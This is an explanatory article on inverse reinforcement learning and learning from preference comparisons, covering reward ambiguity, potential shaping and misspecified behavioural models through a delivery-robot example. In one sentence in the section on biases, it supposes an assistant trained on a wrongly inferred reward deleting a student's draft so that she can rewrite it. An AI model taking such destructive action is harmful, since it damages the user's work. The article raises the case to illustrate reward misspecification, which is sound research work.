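# Learning rewards from imperfect demonstrations: the limits of inverse reinforcement learning and what preference comparisons add

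## Two ways to learn a reward: from demonstrations and from comparisons

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a reward function from people. The reward function represents what they want from a task by giving each step of behaviour a number for how good it is. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers this function from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone attempting the task. Preference-based reward learning infers it from people's answers to questions about which of two or more behaviours is better. A robot or other agent can then learn to act in ways that get high numbers.

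People use reward learning because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

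### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer's door. The short route crosses a crowded plaza and takes two steps. The long route follows quiet streets past three corners and takes four. A state is the robot's situation at a given moment, which here means being at the depot, in the plaza, at one of the corners or at the door. An action is something the robot can do in a state. At the depot, it can head for the plaza or for the first corner. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always go by the streets" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the depot". A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one trip, and a segment is any piece of a trajectory.

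Now attach rewards. Entering the plaza earns −2, because the robot gets in people's way; reaching a street corner earns 0; reaching the door earns 10. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the short route earns −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 and the long route earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy takes the long route. With γ = 0.8, the returns are 6 and 5.12, so the best policy takes the short route. Someone who sees the robot's owner choose the long route can therefore learn about the owner's dislike of the plaza only by also assuming how patient the owner is. When outcomes depend on chance, we compare policies by their expected return, the average over many trips. A policy is suboptimal if it earns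 less return than the best possible policy under the true reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with known rewards and searches for a policy with a high expected return. In reward learning, the rewards themselves (here −2, 0 and 10) are unknown.

### From data to policy

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Preference-based reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| The person | performs the task | watches two segments and picks the better one |
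| The data | trajectories | pairs of segments, each with a choice |
| The assumption | how actions depend on the reward | how choices depend on the reward |
| The fitted reward | makes the demonstrations optimal or probable | makes the recorded choices probable |
| The last step | train a policy on the fitted reward | train a policy on the fitted reward |

In the IRL case, an operator steers the robot by remote control and takes the long route, by the streets. Suppose the program already has every reward except the plaza penalty p, takes γ to be 0.9, and assumes that the operator chose the best route. The short route would earn 9 − p and the long one earns 7.29, so p must be at least 1.71. Inferring this bound from the operator's action requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's actions or choices depend on the reward. Under a looser model, in which people take better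 options more often but not always, the same trip would only make large penalties more probable than small ones.

Real problems have too many unknowns for a single inequality, so most algorithms work in a loop. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the common pattern, which is to update the reward's parameters, adjust the policy to maximise return under the current reward, and repeat until neither changes much. These algorithms therefore usually train a policy while inferring the reward as well as afterwards.

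A simpler option, called behaviour cloning, is to copy the expert's actions without learning a reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it will have learned nothing about what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. A reward that favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs still applies there. A reward can also carry over to a robot whose body differs from the expert's, even though the expert's actions may be wrong for that robot.

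In preference-based learning, the person compares clips of the robot's behaviour and doesn't have to control it. Shown one clip of the robot weaving through the plaza and another of it rolling along a street, they pick the street. The program then adjusts its reward estimate so that the street clip has a higher total reward than the plaza clip. The person's choices are usually described with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option rises with the difference between the two options' values. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run at the same time: a policy generates trajectories, a person compares pairs of segments from them, and a neural network fits a reward to all the answers so far. The policy trains on the current reward estimate, which changes its behaviour and therefore the segments that the person compares next.

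The two kinds of data also differ in who chooses what the program learns from. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) points out that the robot is passive during a demonstration, but with comparisons it can choose which pair of trajectories to show, and so can target whatever is still uncertain. However, a comparison carries very little information, because it supplies only one choice between two whole trajectories, while a demonstration supplies an action at every time step.

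### Origins

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, two for when the whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of trajectories. Many rewards fit the same policy, a problem they called degeneracy. As a heuristic, they chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. A linear programme can find this reward efficiently.

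Four years later, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) set the easier goal of performing about as well as the expert. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "in the plaza" and "at the door", so a policy's expected return depends only on how often, after discounting, it meets each feature. On the short route the discounted counts are 1 for the plaza and 0.9 for the door; on the long route they are 0 and 0.729. Multiplying by the weights −2 and 10 gives back the returns of 7 and 7.29. If a learned policy's counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its return differs from the expert's by at most ε for any true weight vector of length at most 1. The policy can therefore meet the goal even if the algorithm never finds the expert's reward. But if the expert is clumsy, a policy that matches its counts will perform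 about as poorly.

Probabilistic versions followed. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007 replaced the single best reward with a probability distribution over rewards. It starts from a prior belief and gives more weight to rewards under which the demonstrated actions lead to high returns. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference Elicitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thought the exact form of that weighting ad hoc and proposed a more general version with separate prior beliefs about the reward and about the policy. (The "preferences" in their title are ones they infer from behaviour. Nobody in their experiments compares anything.)

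Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, finds the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature counts and otherwise assumes as little as possible. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. For the delivery robot, with returns of 7.29 and 7, this rule predicts the long route on about 57 per cent of trips. A person who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. The model allows for imperfect demonstrations, but only if worse choices become exponentially less likely as their return falls.

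Learning from comparisons has a separate origin in robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had swarm robots in mind, where an expert can hardly put herself in the place of one robot among many and usually does not know what each one should do. In each round of their method, the robot shows a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program fits an estimate of policy return to the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to generate new candidates. The estimate assigns a value to a whole policy, summarised by the share of time the robot spends in each cluster of sensor and motor readings. They aimed to keep the number of rankings between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and tested the method on a robot finding its way through a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise. Their sequel, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and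 Sebag, 2012), added active selection of the behaviours that the expert ranks.

Christiano and colleagues applied the same basic approach to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Their main practical change was to have people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the benchmark tasks without access to their built-in rewards. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

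### Comparisons, demonstrations and scores

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead of giving "an absolute numerical score", and found that comparisons were easier to give in some domains. IRL doesn't need people to supply absolute reward values either. The operator who steers the robot along the streets never says that the plaza is worth −2. Numbers appear only in IRL's output, and the data may not fix their scale or offset.

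Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. In the delivery example, multiplying by 100 makes the returns 700 and 729, and the best route stays the same. The effect of adding a constant to every step depends on the task. If all the options last equally long, it doesn't change their ranking. Christiano and colleagues compare clips of equal length, so they can normalise their learned rewards to an average of zero. The robot's two trips have different lengths and end at the door. Subtracting 1 from every step lowers the returns to 5.1 for the short route and about 3.85 for the long one, which reverses the choice.

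Methods that learn from scores do take absolute values as input. A person watches one behaviour and gives it, say, seven out of ten, and the designers have to assume that a seven means the same thing on different days and from different raters. Bıyık studies two intermediate forms of feedback. One is a slider that people use to show how much better one trajectory is than another, and the other is a set of labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which put behaviours in order without measuring the distances between them. Because demonstrations are not scores, evidence that comparisons are easier to give than scores doesn't show that they are easier to give, or more informative, than demonstrations.

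### The complaints against IRL

One of the three complaints critics make about IRL is that the reward is ambiguous. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

Another problem is that demonstrators are suboptimal. Akrour and colleagues called this the main limitation of the approach, since an expert's recorded behaviour is rarely optimal, especially when the expert and robot have different bodies. Bıyık lists awkward remote controls, robots with many joints and people's cognitive limits as causes. He also cites a study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, even a flawless recording of a competent driver would teach the car the wrong reward.

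The remaining complaint is that demonstrations are noisy. An operator who knows the better route but takes a wrong turn on one trip in ten adds noise, as does a sensor that logs the wrong corner. An operator who always cuts across the plaza out of habit has a systematic fault instead. Recording more trips helps with the occasional wrong turns, provided the behavioural model describes them correctly, but not with the habit.

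Advocates claim that comparisons avoid most or all of these problems. Akrour and colleagues argue that the expert only needs to know which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal, not how to solve the task, let alone perform it perfectly. She can also judge behaviour that no competent demonstrator would show, which should help narrow down the reward. And she has fewer chances to make a mistake when choosing between two clips than during a long demonstration.

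That argument is plausible but needs testing, because learning from comparisons has a version of each difficulty. The reward that Christiano and colleagues fitted was also determined only up to an added constant, and their model assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. And some IRL methods work without a perfect expert. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred rewards from suboptimal demonstrators in random decision problems and mazes, and the policies they trained on those rewards beat the demonstrators when scored on the demonstrators' own reward functions. However, the demonstrators were simulated, and their mistakes followed exactly the exponential form that the method assumed.

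## Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

In the delivery example, the operator's trip along the streets put a lower bound of 1.71 on the plaza penalty p, given a reward of 10 at the door. Suppose the program doesn't know the door's reward, d, either. With γ = 0.9, the long route earns 0.729d and the short route earns 0.9d − p, so the operator's choice is optimal whenever p ≥ 0.171d. The true values, p = 2 and d = 10, satisfy this, but so do p = 20 and d = 100. So do p = 0 and d = −10, which describe an operator who doesn't mind the plaza but dislikes reaching the door, and takes the streets to delay it. More recordings of the same trip would not rule out any of these pairs.

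The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed data under stated assumptions, here that the demonstrator is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines similar sets for imperfect demonstrators. If even unlimited data would leave several rewards in the set, the reward is only partially identifiable. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect this ambiguity to be irreducible, because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

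### The feasible set as a system of inequalities

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it pays:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

A reward function belongs to the feasible set if it satisfies all these inequalities. The all-zero reward satisfies them however the demonstrator behaves, because it makes every Q-value zero and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.

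Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out the condition in matrix form, following Ng and Russell. Let V list the value of each state, which is the expected return from there under π. R_π lists the rewards for the demonstrator's actions and R_a the rewards for choosing action a instead. The matrices T_π and T_a hold the corresponding probabilities of moving from each state to every other. Since V = R_π + γT_πV, it follows that V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequalities gives

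R_π − R_a + γ(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R_π ≥ 0 for every action a.

The first difference compares the immediate rewards of two actions, and the remaining term compares what follows them. If γ and the transition probabilities are known, only the rewards are unknown, and the inequalities are linear in them. A linear programme, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can therefore search the set of feasible rewards. Linearity also means that multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward.

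There is also a recipe for constructing every member of the set, which appears in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Choose any value V(s) for each state. Choose a shortfall A(s, a) of zero for the demonstrator's action and of zero or more for every other action. Then set

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a),

where s′ is the next state and E takes the average over possible next states. Consider a grid of 100 squares with five actions in each. The reward has 500 entries, and the recipe leaves 100 values and 400 shortfalls to choose. So knowing the demonstrator's entire policy removes none of the 500 degrees of freedom. It only fixes the sign of 400 of them.

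### Changes that leave optimal behaviour the same

Besides positive scaling, a less obvious change that no optimal policy can reveal is potential shaping. It gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A terminal state, where the task ends, must have a potential of zero.

In a corridor with a start, a middle and a goal, moving from the start to the middle earns 0 and moving from the middle to the goal earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the middle has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of 0, the first step earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 and the second earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. The reward has moved from the second step to the first, but the return from the start is still 9.

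A robot gains nothing extra by shuttling between the start and the middle. Each step forward earns 9, but stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which discounts to −9 and cancels the gain. Over a whole trajectory, all the added terms cancel except the potential of the first state, so the total discounted reward of every trajectory from the same start changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). This is why shaping preserves the optimal policies, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Their theorem also has a converse, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards for transitions preserves the optimal policies in every environment and for every reward.

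The condition on terminal states explains why subtracting 1 from every step reversed the choice of delivery route. A potential of 10 in every state would subtract 1 from each step, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. But the door ends the trip, so its potential must be 0, and the last step loses 10 instead of 1. Both routes then lose exactly 10 in discounted return, so the long one still scores higher.

When chance affects an action's outcome, the reward can also be changed by redistribution over next states. This changes the rewards for the possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal chance, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so an agent that maximises expected return acts the same under both.

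Scaling, shaping and redistribution are all special cases of optimality-preserving transformations. These can assign a new value to every state, as long as the optimal actions yield exactly that value on average and all other actions yield less, by any amount. Raising the plaza penalty from 2 to 200 is one such transformation, since the long route was already better.

### What the demonstrator's policy determines

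*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which of these changes unlimited data cannot rule out. If the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action, an optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, which leave the set of optimal actions in each state unchanged. This condition usually rules out the all-zero reward, because every action is optimal under that reward and the demonstrator would therefore sometimes take every action in every state.

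A different set of rewards fits the demonstrations when the demonstrator makes mistakes in a regular way. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator judges each action by the return it would bring if she acted optimally from then on, while a maximum-entropy demonstrator takes into account that her later actions will also be partly random. In both models, the inverse temperature β sets how reliably she picks the better option. Skalse and colleagues proved that the demonstrator's policy in either model determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution.

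Such a policy reveals more about the rewards because the frequency of each action depends on how much better it is than the others. With β = 1, the operator of the delivery robot still goes through the plaza on many trips, because the two returns differ by only 0.29. If every reward were 100 times as large, the gap would be 29 and she would almost never enter the plaza. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the rewards, but only if they know β, because doubling β has the same effect on her behaviour as doubling every reward.

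For a maximum-entropy policy with β = 1, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the remaining rewards in closed form:

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and ν is any function of the state. The terms in ν are just potential shaping with Φ = −ν. In the grid with 500 reward entries, this leaves 100 free numbers instead of 500. A demonstrator who errs in exactly this way reveals more about her reward than a perfect one does. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, however, people are rarely either perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

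Even more rewards fit recorded demonstrations, because recordings show the policy only in the states the demonstrator reaches. If she always goes by the streets, the data don't show how she would behave in the plaza. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make entering the plaza worthwhile.

| Change to the reward | Does it alter an optimal policy? | Does it alter a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy with fixed β? | Is it still safe for optimal policies if the transition probabilities change? |
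|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping | No | No | Yes, if γ stays the same |
| Redistribution over next states | No | No | Not in general |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | No | Yes | Not in general |

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same result. Someone who wants an optimal policy for the demonstrator's environment can use any reward with the same optimal actions as the true one. The all-zero reward also fits the demonstrations, but it makes every action optimal, so a robot trained on it might do anything. Skalse and colleagues point out that even rewards with the same optimal actions carry a practical risk, because training often stops short of the best policy, and two rewards that agree on the best policy may rank the others differently.

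It also matters whether the purpose is to imitate someone or to find out what she wants, a distinction Skalse and Abate draw. A door reward of −10 would reproduce the operator's trips, but it would badly misrepresent what she wants.

A reward that fits the demonstrations can also lead to the wrong choice when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks add a fourth corner to the street route, so that it now earns 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56. The plaza route still earns 9 − p. With the true penalty of 2, the plaza route earns 7 and is now better. With a penalty of 5, which fits the original demonstration equally well, it earns only 4, so the robot keeps to the streets.

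Redistributing reward between outcomes causes a similar failure when the odds change. When the action's two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so no behaviour at those odds can distinguish the two reward functions. If the odds become 90 to 10, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. Another action that reliably earns 1.5 is then the better choice under the first function but not under the second.

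Skalse and colleagues proved that the discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. For any set of numbers assigned to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, there is a reward function that has those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment but differs from the true reward only by redistribution in the old one. In the example, rewards of 124.75 and −122.75 average 1 when they are equally likely and 100 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. The result applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators.

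This is a worst case, though, and it requires rewards that depend on the next state and have no limit on their size. If the designers know that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the most favourable redistribution is 10 and −8. That averages 8.2 at odds of 90 to 10 but only 1.18 at 51 to 49, so small changes in the odds do limited damage. Making rewards depend only on the current state and action prevents redistribution altogether. But this restriction doesn't make transfer safe, because the roadworks example involved no chance.

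### How algorithms choose one reward

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function, so they need a rule for choosing among the feasible ones. Choi and Kim write a version of the maximum-separation heuristic from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as the linear programme

maximise Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s, a)|

over all the feasible rewards whose entries lie between −Rmax and Rmax. The first sum adds up the margins by which the demonstrator's actions beat the others. The second penalises non-zero rewards, with a weight λ that the designer sets. Without the limit Rmax there might be no best answer, because doubling every reward would double the whole objective. Ng and Russell's original version used only the smallest margin in each state. Choi and Kim found the sum more successful, since the smallest margin may fail to discriminate when several policies are optimal.

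Applying this rule to the delivery robot gives odd results. With the corners fixed at 0 and the other rewards limited to between −10 and 10, the margin is p − 0.171d. When λ = 0, the programme selects p = 10 and d = −10, which implies that the operator hates both the plaza and the door. When λ = 0.5, it selects p = 10 and d = 0. That reward explains the trip, but a robot trained on it would have no reason to leave the depot if it could stay there. The rule fails because both routes end at the door, so the demonstration gives hardly any evidence about the door's value.

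Other maximum-margin methods measure the separation differently. Apprenticeship learning limits the length of the vector of feature weights instead of the size of each weight. Gammelli and colleagues describe a successor, maximum-margin planning, which requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. Each is a reasonable way to choose a single reward, but the reward that maximises the margin may not match what the person wants.

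Bayesian IRL usually reduces its distribution over rewards to the average or the most probable reward. If two rewards make the demonstrations equally likely, the prior alone determines their relative probability, however many demonstrations arrive.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a flat prior, which gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. For example, one door might lead to a single prize and another to a choice of two, with the value of each prize drawn at random from the same range. The better of the two prizes beats the single one two times in three, so the flat prior favours the second door.

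Maximum-entropy IRL fits the reward to how often the operator takes each route. If the operator uses the streets on nine trips in ten, the exponential rule implies that the two returns differ by log 9, or about 2.2. This narrows the set to pairs with p − 0.171d = 2.2, such as p = 2.2 and d = 0, or p = 3.9 and d = 10. The entropy principle concerns the spread of trajectories, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these pairs. The choice depends on a penalty on large weights or on where the algorithm starts. If the operator always uses the streets, no finite difference in returns fits, and the weights grow without limit unless they are penalized.

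In each case the demonstrations support many other rewards at least as well as the chosen one, so the choice is an assumption. Some assumptions are well founded. Anyone designing a delivery robot knows that arriving is good, so they can add the condition d > 0. This excludes the operator who dreads the door, whom more trips could never rule out.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the same person in different circumstances can also shrink the set of rewards that fit. If the door reward is again known to be 10, the original trip shows that p is at least 1.71. If the operator switches to the plaza once the roadworks add a fourth corner, then 9 − p ≥ 6.56, so p is at most 2.44. Together, the two trips place the true penalty of 2 between 1.71 and 2.44, whereas repeating either trip would have given only one of these bounds.

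Skalse and colleagues regard this as more promising than mixing types of data from a single environment, because most of those types leave similar ambiguities. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which studies how to select informative feedback, gives an example of two environments where every reward that fits the demonstrations in the first also fits those in the second, but not the other way round. Teaching in the first therefore produces a reward that works in both, while teaching in the second can produce one that fails in the first, even with unlimited feedback. The result depends on how widely the feature counts of possible trajectories differ, because a feature's weight can't be inferred if its count never varies.

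A learner could also gather such evidence deliberately. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects expert demonstrations over several rounds, using dynamics from a finite set.

However, more environments don't compensate for poor demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses K experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. If each expert may fall short of the assumed optimum by ε, the bound on the error increases by 2Kε, and collecting more samples doesn't reduce that term.

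### Acting without settling on one reward

Further demonstrations aren't always available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods then take an arbitrary feasible reward and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the action, policy or estimate x whose worst loss over the whole feasible set F is smallest:

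minimise over x: max over R in F of loss(R, x).

Suppose the delivery robot faces the roadworks knowing only that p lies between 1.71 and 10. Taking the streets loses at most 0.73 compared with the better route, when p is 1.71, while taking the plaza could lose as much as 7.56, when p is 10. The streets are therefore the robust choice. With the true penalty of 2, the plaza would be better, but only by 0.44.

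The smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for a given task. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The program has to estimate how much more she would gain from a policy that always steers right than from one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible rewards allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by about 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive differences, the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

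Planning for the worst case can be too cautious and is often hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on reward centroids, therefore average over the feasible rewards. Because expected return is linear in the reward, finding the policy with the best average performance is the same as planning with the average reward. They restrict the set of rewards so that it favors no policy in advance in the demonstrator's own environment, though it may favor some in a new one. For an optimal demonstrator with one action per state, the average reward amounts to 1 for repeating her action in a state she visited and 0 for doing anything else there. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, it is the logarithm of the probability that she takes each action.

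In the original environment, planning with this average reward gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward, provided the behavioural model is right. To test the reward in a changed environment, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every movement action in a grid of 100 squares. In the squares the expert had visited, the resulting policy tended to repeat her actions, even though they now moved the agent the opposite way. So averaging over rewards without further knowledge leads back towards copying the expert. IRL's advantage over behaviour cloning in new situations depends on the designers choosing the right features, because the demonstrations alone don't provide it.

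## How mistakes and noise in demonstrations distort the inferred reward

Every estimate of the plaza penalty so far has depended on a behavioural model. If the operator doesn't act as the model assumes, the program may infer the wrong reward, and more recordings may only increase its confidence in that reward. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. Skalse and Abate expect some of it in almost any real application, because avoiding it would require a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour, and such an account would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

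### What the standard models make of a mistake

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal demonstrator takes only the actions with the highest Q*:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max over a′ of Q*(s, a′).

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes takes every action, but prefers the better ones:

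π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)).

A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises her return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(sₜ)))].

The entropy H is largest when all her actions are equally likely, and α = 1/β sets the size of the bonus. Her policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, except that the value of the next state is α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) instead of the value of its best action.

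Suppose the operator of the delivery robot knows the streets are better but turns into the plaza by accident on one trip in ten. The door is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and the true plaza penalty is 2. An optimal demonstrator would use both routes only if they were equally good, so a program that assumes optimality must set the penalty at exactly 1.71. One accident in a thousand trips would have the same effect. If she makes enough different mistakes to eventually take every action in every state, the only rewards that still fit are those that make all actions equally good in every state, such as the all-zero reward.

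A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the penalty from how often the accidents happen. With β = 1 and nine street trips in ten, it infers the penalty of 3.9 found earlier. That estimate is too high because the operator's true β is about 7.6, which makes her more reliable than the program assumes.

The maximum-entropy model gives the same answer here, since the operator has a choice only at the depot. The two models differ when one choice leads to others. Suppose that, with α = 1 and no discounting, one action leads to a single option worth 5 and a second action leads to two options worth 4.8 each. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the first action more often. A maximum-entropy demonstrator values the second at 4.8 + ln 2 ≈ 5.5 and so takes it more often, although it earns less. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough description of people who avoid plans that a single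 mistake would spoil. For example, a traveller might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections she could miss.

### Slips, habits, false beliefs and faulty recordings

Random slips do limited harm under the Boltzmann model as long as the better action remains the more common one. Suppose the operator would take the streets on 95 per cent of trips, but slips reduce this to 70 per cent. With β = 1, the inferred advantage of the streets falls from ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 to ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The advantage is still positive, so a robot that maximises the inferred reward will always take the streets.

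Now suppose she takes the plaza on 70 per cent of trips out of habit, even though she would agree that the streets are better. The program infers that the plaza route is worth 0.85 more, and so puts the penalty at 0.86 instead of 2. More recordings don't correct this error. After ten trips, a rough 95 per cent interval around the 0.85 runs from −0.5 to 2.2, which is too wide to establish which route she prefers. After a thousand trips it runs from 0.71 to 0.98, so the program concludes with near certainty, and wrongly, that she prefers the plaza.

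Small samples cause a different problem, which more recordings do fix. Even an operator who follows the Boltzmann model exactly, with β = 1, takes the streets on only 57 per cent of trips. In about 37 per cent of five-trip samples, she will use the plaza more often than the streets.

False beliefs can be as misleading as habits. If the operator wrongly thinks that the streets have four corners, she expects a return of 6.56 from the streets and 7 from the plaza, so she takes the plaza every time. A program that assumes she is optimal and knows the map infers that the penalty is at most 1.71, which is below the true value. Limited skill has a similar effect. An operator who can't steer round tight corners has a good reason to use the plaza, but a program that assumes she can will infer that she doesn't much mind the crowd.

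Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people often do. But a model that includes only random error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely, so it can't distinguish a student who underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong systematic bias can be worse. If the program is built on the assumption that she overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant trained on that reward might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

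Sensor noise can resemble either slips or habits. If 90 per cent of trips use the streets, a sensor that mislabels a fifth of the trips on each route records 74 per cent as street trips, so the streets still appear to be the better route. If 57 per cent of trips use the streets, a sensor that logs 30 per cent of street trips as plaza trips, and never the reverse, records only 40 per cent as street trips. The plaza then appears to be the better route, however many trips the sensor records.

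### Why the fitted reward follows the demonstrator

Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the reward to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and actions have deterministic outcomes, the log-probability of a trajectory is its return minus a normalising term. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to a feature's weight is therefore

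(average count in the demonstrations) − (average count that the current reward predicts).

The fit raises a feature's weight as long as the demonstrators encounter that feature more often than the current reward predicts. Suppose the remote control lags, so the operator waits at the first corner on every trip. If the current reward doesn't predict the wait, the fit will increase the reward for being at that corner, and a robot trained on that reward may learn to linger there. A frequently visited state doesn't always get a high reward, though. The robot has to pass the corners to reach the door by the streets, so a reward at the door can account for those visits.

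The fit stops when the predicted counts equal the demonstrators' counts. As in apprenticeship learning, a policy that reproduces those counts earns the same true return as the demonstrators, provided the features capture the true reward. For the operator who takes the plaza on 70 per cent of trips, that return is 7.09, while the best policy earns 7.29.

A robot can do better or worse than the operator if it maximises the fitted reward instead of reproducing her mixture of routes. If she takes the streets on 70 per cent of trips, she averages 7.20, and the robot removes her slips by always taking the streets, which earns 7.29. If she takes the plaza on 70 per cent of trips, the robot exaggerates her habit by always taking the plaza and earns 7, less than her average.

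### How wrong the behavioural model can be

These examples don't show how far a demonstrator can depart from a model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for a program with unlimited data, using two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

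| Model the program assumes | Demonstrators from whom it recovers the right optimal policies | Demonstrators from whom it recovers the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who take exactly the optimal actions | None, except in a trivial environment |
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with any β |
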